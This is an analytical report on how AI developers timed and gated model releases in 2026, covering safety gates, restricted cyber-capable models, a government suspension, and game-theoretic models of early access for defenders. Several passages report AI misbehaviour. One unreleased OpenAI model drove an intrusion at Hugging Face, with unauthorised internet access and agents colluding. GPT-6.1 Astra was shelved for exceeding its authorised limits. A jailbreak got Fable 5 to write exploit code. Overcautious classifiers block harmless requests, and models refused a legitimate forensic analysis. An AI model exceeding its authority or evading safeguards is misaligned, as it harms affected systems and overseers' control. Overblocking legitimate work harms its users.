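A developer may hold back a finished model because of the harm it could do, even with enough chips to serve it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave safety as a reason for the order of their releases, alongside the integration and capacity problems that Altman had cited a year earlier. The US government also began to influence release dates, and in June its intervention led Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after launch.

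### How a safety gate works

A safety gate makes a model's release depend on the result of a test. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It then tests whether the model reaches that threshold, often using a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards and test them before deciding whether to release the model, restrict it to selected users or cancel it.

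Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with thresholds of this kind. These frameworks cover whether a company may deploy a model, but not when it should do so or who should get it first.

Release requirements can still change the order in which models come out. If a company's strongest model needs safeguards that don't exist yet, the company can release a weaker model first, even one it finished later. The weaker model is also good for testing the new safeguards, because a failure would do less damage. Anthropic followed this sequence in the spring of 2026.

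### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in testing the model found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability is useful for both repairing and attacking software.

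Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that could use it for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's terms restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of the model might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. This was the company's first review of this kind.

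Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its formal safety gates, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed risks such as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It restricted the model on its own judgement about cyberattacks. Someone who knew only the policy and the test results would probably have expected a general release.

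### Security, cost or publicity?

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the security explanation. Landolt and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. They also cite Mozilla, which used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison did not get access but still thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

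A sceptic could answer that Anthropic couldn't afford to serve the model to everyone, and that citing security was more flattering than admitting a shortage. Anthropic was short of chips during those months, and it charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7.

A company that is only short of chips can charge a high price and sell to anyone willing to pay it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, without restricting customers to one kind of work. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price. Two months later it sold a model of the same class to the public at $10 per million input tokens. Cost may have made a general release in April difficult, but it does little to explain why Anthropic restricted customers to one kind of work.

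Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is a memorable way to advertise it, and Anthropic filed to go public six months later. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes a New York Times columnist who insisted that the limited release was "not a publicity stunt", which suggests that he expected some readers to think it was. Anthropic could have welcomed the attention and still believed the model was dangerous. The findings from Mozilla and the British institute indicate that the danger was real.

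### Opus 4.7 as a trial for new safeguards

Anthropic said it would try out safeguards for stronger models on a weaker one. In a passage Willison quotes from its April announcement, the company said it planned to launch the safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which would let it improve them at lower risk. Opus 4.7 came out the following week, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* calls it "the first such model".

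The new safeguards detected and blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. Security professionals with legitimate reasons could apply to a verification programme. Anthropic had also tried during training to reduce the model's cyber skills without weakening its other abilities. It expected to apply what it learned from real use of the safeguards to a broad release of models like Mythos.

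Opus 4.7 was also better at programming than Opus 4.6 at the same price, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to release it. Even so, it is one of the clearest examples of an interim release that could let a developer release a stronger model sooner.

At first Anthropic did not know when the safeguards would be ready. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing the model then largely because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails".

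In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff off other work on several teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards, only to a few Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations and block those that look dangerous. In most cases Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead. This weaker interim model, which Anthropic had released earlier in the year, thus became part of Fable's safeguards.

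Because a classifier can't always distinguish an attacker from a programmer fixing a bug, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. As an invented example, suppose customers send 100,000 requests about software security, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Widening the margin raises those figures to 99 and 5%, which stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones.

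Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected fewer mistaken refusals as testing continued. A developer that accepts more of them can release a model sooner and improve it in later versions, as Anthropic said it had done with Fable 5.2 in November.

### Three days on sale

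On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

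Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and revealed nothing special about Fable, since less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones.

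This account comes from Anthropic, whose product was taken offline, and the government did not publish its evidence. But Anthropic named several models that others could test, and it had little to gain from a claim that rivals could easily disprove. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

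In the meantime, Anthropic had to tighten the safeguards. It trained a new classifier that blocks the method from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they found the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to explain the suspension as a response to weak protection.

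The dispute exposed a gap in how safety gates work. Anthropic had tested whether its safeguards stopped serious misuse, but the company and the government had not agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much ability they add beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they help with
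- how easily someone can turn them into an attack
- how easily someone can find them

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic helped write the scale after the suspension, so it is unsurprising that the scale supports the company's position.

### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much less restrictive process, including a voluntary review window of 30 days. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

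According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release. Because the test is classified, outsiders may not learn how close a model came to the threshold or which result led to a delay.

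The order did not require licences or approval. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require either. The government used its separate export-control powers to suspend Fable 5. Review before release was therefore voluntary, but the government had shown that it could force a model off the market afterwards.

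OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Around 20 companies took part, and OpenAI hoped to add more the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for a month.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. According to that report, two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration wanted intelligence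 agencies to look for threats before hostile users got the model.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had already announced plans for a broad release "in the coming weeks", so the preview delayed general access only briefly. OpenAI still objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and developers.

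Government review is better supported as the cause of this delay than most of the reasons companies give for delays. OpenAI had an interest in blaming someone else, but press reports named the offices involved, and two weeks earlier the government had shown with Fable 5 that it would intervene. That precedent must also have made a voluntary request harder to refuse. It is less clear whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer, because neither side described a danger that the extra 13 days had removed.

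### Astra from 6 to 6.2

In July 2026, safety testing caused a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation of the incident. OpenAI had been running internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. The investigation found that an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion, which also involved unauthorised internet access and collaboration between AI agents. A check that applies only before public release would not have prevented this, because the model had not yet reached that stage.

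On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. That month it applied new, stricter security requirements to internal work on the model and paused work that did not meet them. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began the rollout on 3 September. Customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

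OpenAI released Astra despite the highest risk rating, but restricted what most customers could do with it and who could use it first. The requirements may have delayed the launch, but outsiders can't measure any delay without knowing when OpenAI originally planned to launch.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Restricting dangerous questions from customers would not solve that problem, because a model can exceed its authority during an ordinary task.

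The following day, OpenAI released the cheaper, weaker GPT-6.1 Sol but stopped the release of the Astra model with the same version number. A list of releases would show only an update a week after GPT-6 Sol, with no sign that another model had been stopped.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the report. OpenAI may have trained the shelved model further or restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The launch post compares 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so customers can see what they gained, but it doesn't explain which fault OpenAI corrected in 6.1 or how.

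### Delayed training is different from delayed release

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, which would produce a new base model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Some headlines treated this as a delayed release, but Anthropic had not yet trained that model. OpenAI, by contrast, already had a trained model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The two kinds of delay affect customers at different times. If pretraining took three months and post-training and testing took another three (invented figures), a run that started in November would lead to a release in May. Starting in January would move the release to July. In the meantime, Anthropic could keep post-training its existing base models and releasing the results. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month the next run had been due to start.

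A company that delays a release may have a much better model internally than the one it sells. Delaying pretraining postpones the better model too, so the gap between the company's internal and public models doesn't widen. It also frees chips for other uses, unless the company delayed because it was waiting for those chips.

### How much a head start could help

Project Glasswing was based on the idea that defenders would benefit from getting a model before attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, turns that idea into a three-player game. An AI company chooses how many weeks to give defenders exclusive access to its new model, while attackers have to use the previous one. The defenders and attackers then race to deal with the same software vulnerabilities.

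Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from a published patch, and write an exploit. They can then do damage every week. Each side attempts one step a week and is more likely to succeed with a better model.

For example, the paper puts the weekly chance of writing a working exploit at 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single vulnerability, and ignoring the route through published patches, gives these averages:

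| Model used | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders use Mythos Preview, attackers use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When attackers and defenders both get the new model, both become faster, but the attackers' lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about 3. If only the defenders get it, they usually finish first.

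The full game has two vulnerabilities and lasts 48 weeks. It measures defenders' welfare as a negative number, where −1 is the damage from one week of attacks on a completely unpatched vulnerability. Each action defenders take also lowers their welfare slightly. When both sides use Mythos Preview, defenders' welfare is −13.22. When attackers stay a generation behind, it rises to −9.47, an improvement of 28%, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26.

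Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but gain little when both sides improve together. As the model shared by both sides advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. The longer process that defenders have to go through, which the researchers blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's estimates for GPT-4o imply that defenders would ship a patch after about 35 weeks on average, before attackers had an exploit at about 39. The later models helped attackers more than defenders, especially with writing exploits.

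A company can't keep attackers one model generation behind forever, and it loses sales while it waits. In the game, if waiting costs 0.05 units per week, the best choice is to give only defenders access to Mythos Preview for 24 weeks. That raises welfare by 3.48 units compared with an immediate public release and lowers the attack frequency to 0.27. The wait costs 1.2 units in total, so the net gain is about 2.3. If waiting cost more than 0.145 units per week, a 24-week wait would be worse than an immediate public release, though a shorter wait might still be better.

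The 24-week figure is not a reliable recommendation because it assumes only two vulnerabilities, and real software has far more. With one vulnerability, the best wait is only 12 weeks. The cost of waiting is also an assumption, since AI companies don't publish what a week's delay costs them.

The success rates are also estimates. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, gave each of them benchmark results and other evidence, and averaged their answers. They then ran trials in which the rates varied according to how much the five disagreed. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of these trials, depending on the pair of models. But one model playing all five experts probably makes similar mistakes in each role, so the true uncertainty is likely larger than their disagreement suggests.

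The game's other simplifications favor different sides. Defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, which makes them stronger than real defenders. Attackers care only about doing damage and not about the cost, which makes them more dangerous than real attackers. The game also leaves out safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, much sooner than would be best in the game, but Fable's classifiers were meant to keep attackers from using the most dangerous abilities. If the classifiers work, defenders keep their advantage after the public release.

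### When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere

The game also assumes that attackers have no other way to get a model as good as the new one. But they might steal it, use a competitor's product or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers. Commey's paper examines how such substitutes affect the value of withholding a model.

A head start protects people only if the chosen defenders put their defences in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

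P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders complete their work, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start, with time measured in years. In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers need a little over a year. At these rates, a head start of 24 weeks, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, would succeed 58% of the time, and one of nine weeks, the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would succeed 33% of the time.

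If attackers need only six months on average, the chance that a 24-week head start succeeds falls to 49%. Each extra week adds less than the one before, because attackers keep looking for substitutes. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence Commey cites comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers may need longer than that to use a downloaded model, or they may steal a better one sooner.

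Withholding a model can also delay ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers. At Commey's example rates, 50% of ordinary defenders and 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute after a year. A public release would therefore give new abilities to a larger share of ordinary defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also help almost all opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute.

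Commey weighs these effects by comparing four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by an open-weight release, immediate open-weight release with default safeguards, and immediate open-weight release without them. In the main example, the head start has the highest welfare score at −1.067, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and release without safeguards −1.955.

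The ranking of the policies changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release without safeguards in 6.8%. Controlled access was best more often when misuse by opportunistic attackers was severe. Its share also rose from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey used a wide range of assumptions instead of a narrow one. These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose to test, not the chances that each policy is right.

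The comparison doesn't settle whether Anthropic or OpenAI released its models at the right time. In Commey's model, public release means anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and keep a copy forever. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own or its partners' computers and can change the safeguards or switch the model off, as it did in June. Fable 5's release falls between controlled access and public release, and Commey's model has no category for that.

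Commey includes the burden safeguards place on defenders, which *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out. Hugging Face ran into this problem after the July break-in, when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

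## What successive releases show about capability gains

The order of releases also determines which two models people compare when a new one comes out, and so how large an improvement they see. If a developer's models improve at a steady rate r, the step from one release to the next is

step = r × time between releases

If two developers both improve their models by 12 points a year on some scale, the one that releases annually gains 12 points per release and the one that releases monthly gains 1. At the end of the year their customers have equally good models, but each monthly release will have looked much less impressive.

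Dividing the gain between two releases by the time between them gives the rate of improvement, but the estimate is less reliable when the interval is short. Suppose scores rise by 12 points a year and each score can be wrong by one point in either direction, so the difference between two scores can be wrong by two. Annual releases would then give an estimate between 10 and 14 points a year, while a single monthly step could indicate anything from a fall of 12 points a year to a rise of 36. To measure the rate, an outsider therefore has to compare models released far apart.

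### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can measure progress over several years, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and it doesn't need a result for every model on every benchmark, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out. In its basic form, it assumes that

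score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. The C values, rescaled, are the index.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a = 0.2, a model at 145 scores 50% and a model at 150 scores 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points for five index points. Between 165 and 170, the score rises only from 98% to 99%. Someone who judges new models by this benchmark alone will think progress has stopped, although the index is still rising because of results on harder tests.

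Epoch AI sets its scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and placing every other model relative to those two. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Scores also have wide margins of error. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38.

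Index points are easier to interpret when compared with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs, for the model to complete it 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that a gain of about five index points went with a doubling of that horizon among the models METR tested. He doubts that the doublings carry over to ordinary work. Internal company data suggest that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how much work they can take over.

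### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The size of GPT-5's gain depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is 24.2 points above GPT-4 (125.8) but only 2.9 above o3 (147.1). By the five-point rule, the first gap corresponds to a time horizon almost 30 times as long, and the second to one about one and a half times as long.

GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was larger than its gain over o3 almost entirely because more time had passed. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4 and 113 days after o3. The gain was 10.1 points a year measured from GPT-4 and 9.4 measured from o3, so progress from o3 to GPT-5 was close to the average pace since GPT-4.

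The pace between GPT-4 and o3 was far from steady, however:

| From | To | Days | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 426 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 206 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| o1 | o3 | 132 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 | 9.4 |

More than half of the improvement between the two flagships came in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The last two rates are too uncertain to conclude that progress was slowing again. For example, if the gap between o3 and GPT-5 were one point larger, the rate in the last row would rise to 12.6.

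If OpenAI had withheld its reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3-pro, until GPT-5, the step from GPT-4o (128.8) to GPT-5 would have been 21.2 points, more than seven times the step from o3. This slightly exaggerates the jump the public would have seen, because OpenAI would still have released GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in between, and GPT-4.5 was well ahead of GPT-4o.

Free ChatGPT users did see something like that larger step, because few of them had been using reasoning models before GPT-5. They got the full benefit only when their question went to the reasoning model, which is the one that scored 150 on the index.

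### How reviewers judged GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many reviewers. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" two days after the launch. Simon Willison, who had used it before release, was much more positive. He found that it rarely made mistakes, but he didn't consider it a dramatic leap ahead of other models.

Willison compared GPT-5 with the other models available in August 2025, which is the right comparison for someone choosing a model. That comparison can't show how much OpenAI's models had improved since GPT-4, and he didn't claim it could. Marcus measured GPT-5 against the expectations OpenAI had raised over more than two years, and made little allowance for the improvements it had already released under other names. Some of his criticism doesn't depend on that comparison, since GPT-5 still made kinds of mistakes he had pointed out in earlier models.

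OpenAI encouraged the narrower comparison by advertising GPT-5's gains over o3. The broken router then made a poor first impression worse. Later that month, Epoch AI took the interim releases into account when it compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the generations before them. It found that both were major leaps on benchmarks, and suggested that the many releases in between had made the second leap less noticeable.

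That comparison is evidence against the claim that GPT-5 was a small advance on GPT-4, but it doesn't show what was new for a customer who had been paying for o3.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored 167, 17 points above GPT-5. That gain was smaller than the 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but OpenAI achieved it in only 392 days, so the rate of improvement rose from 10.1 to 15.8 points a year.

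The interim models again made the improvement look smaller at launch. GPT-5.6 had been generally available for 56 days when Astra came out, and at the average pace for the period, scores would rise about 2.4 points in that time. A single interim release could also mislead. GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5 and scored no higher. Anyone who treated that result as the trend would have concluded in November 2025, ten months before Astra, that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

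Scores from different editions of the index don't match exactly, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks. For example, o1 has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. GPT-5 stays at 150 because Epoch AI fixes it there. A shift of 0.4 is small compared with the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra, but it would be a seventh of the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Astra's score is also less certain than the older ones, since it lies well above both fixed points and depends on the few benchmarks that are still hard for it.

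### One company's pace and the field's

According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI links the change roughly to the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by 40% from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. If so, the acceleration is real but mainly covers the kinds of tasks developers train for.

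Looking only at the field's best score can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by developer and found that only OpenAI's progress sped up that year. OpenAI then led for long enough that its trend became the field's trend. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too.

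The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Naam reports that METR studied the company's internal scores and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. nostalgebraist suspects that the cause was the same large-scale reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. Index scores can't show which explanation is right, because either would make them rise faster.

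### The o3 that OpenAI showed and the o3 it sold

The measured gain between releases also depends on whether the score came from the model that customers received. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it reported record results on ARC-AGI, visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, and on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. Outside testers got much lower scores from the public o3 in April 2025.

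| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Public o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |

Both the model and the amount of computing it used on each task had changed between the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, said OpenAI had confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December and that all of its settings used less computing. OpenAI had also trained the December version on most of ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles.

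The December test ran the same preview at two levels of computing, which gives some idea of what computing alone can do. At the lower level, the model made 6 attempts and used about 330,000 tokens per puzzle. At the higher level, it made 1,024 attempts and used about 172 times as many tokens. Its score rose by 11.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of tokens.

At that rate, computing would have to be halved more than 14 times to lower the score from 75.7% to 53%, which would leave the public model about 16 tokens per puzzle, far fewer than it used. The calculation is crude, since extra computing usually helps most when a model has little of it, but it suggests that reduced computing wasn't the only cause. o3-pro, which thinks for longer, reached 59% in June, so more computing raised the score, but not to the preview's level.

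The FrontierMath problems had also changed. OpenAI's December result came from 180 problems and what one of its executives called aggressive use of computing, while Epoch AI tested the public model on 290 problems. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from OpenAI using more computing or better software around the model, or from the different problems. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the public o3 can have solved at most 29 of the original 180 (16%), so the change of problems would explain only part of the gap.

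OpenAI's December scores showed what an early version of o3 could do at great expense, while the version customers bought in April was cheaper and faster. Mixing the two versions' scores makes comparisons with later models misleading. GPT-5 scored about 66% on ARC-AGI-1 in August 2025, which was lower than the preview's score but clearly higher than that of the public o3, the model it replaced. The index score of 147.1 used above is for the public o3.

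### Progress in the base model

Index scores measure finished models, so they combine the effects of better pretraining with those of everything the developer adds afterwards. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement of pretraining alone, going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of development.

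The measure is log-perplexity, a base model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

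Those differences are larger than they look because each applies to every token the model reads or writes. Pachocki associates 0.99 with fluent conversation and 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning. He writes that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A fall in log-perplexity therefore indicates that a base model has improved, but gives little idea of what it will be able to do.

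Log-perplexity fell slowly for years and then steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out one unreleased model. The lines fall by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Each model's position depends on its release date, and its base model may have been finished long before then.

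Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same chart that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, differed little, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The published values fit his account. GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and o3, two years later, was at 0.902. METR's break in the trend falls in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

GPT-4.5 is the exception he notes. At 0.876, it was clearly better than the models around it. Otherwise, OpenAI's customers saw hardly any improvement in pretraining between 2023 and the end of 2025.

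The version numbers did not indicate this. GPT-5 belongs to the flat part of the chart despite its new whole number, and the steep part began with an interim release that OpenAI sold as a programming model. Someone who expected a new base model whenever the first digit changed would have looked for the break at the wrong time twice, in August 2025 and September 2026.

### How much came from post-training

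Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December and published his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that log-perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He then compared it with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

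| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in log-perplexity. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same value, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same base model. On Epoch AI's own index, 18.3 of the 21.2 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 had already come with o3. Nearly all of the improvement that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4o therefore came from post-training and from letting the model reason for longer.

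Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. These interim releases reused a base model, which takes less compute than pretraining a new one.

GPT-4.5 shows that a better base model matters too. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without reasoning step by step, although its post-training may also have been better. But log-perplexity can't be converted into index points at a fixed rate. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points with a fall of 0.028 in log-perplexity. By METR's line, log-perplexity fell by about 0.09 between February 2026 and Astra's release in September. At GPT-4.5's rate, that would have added 32 points, but OpenAI's models gained only 17 in the whole period from GPT-5 to Astra.

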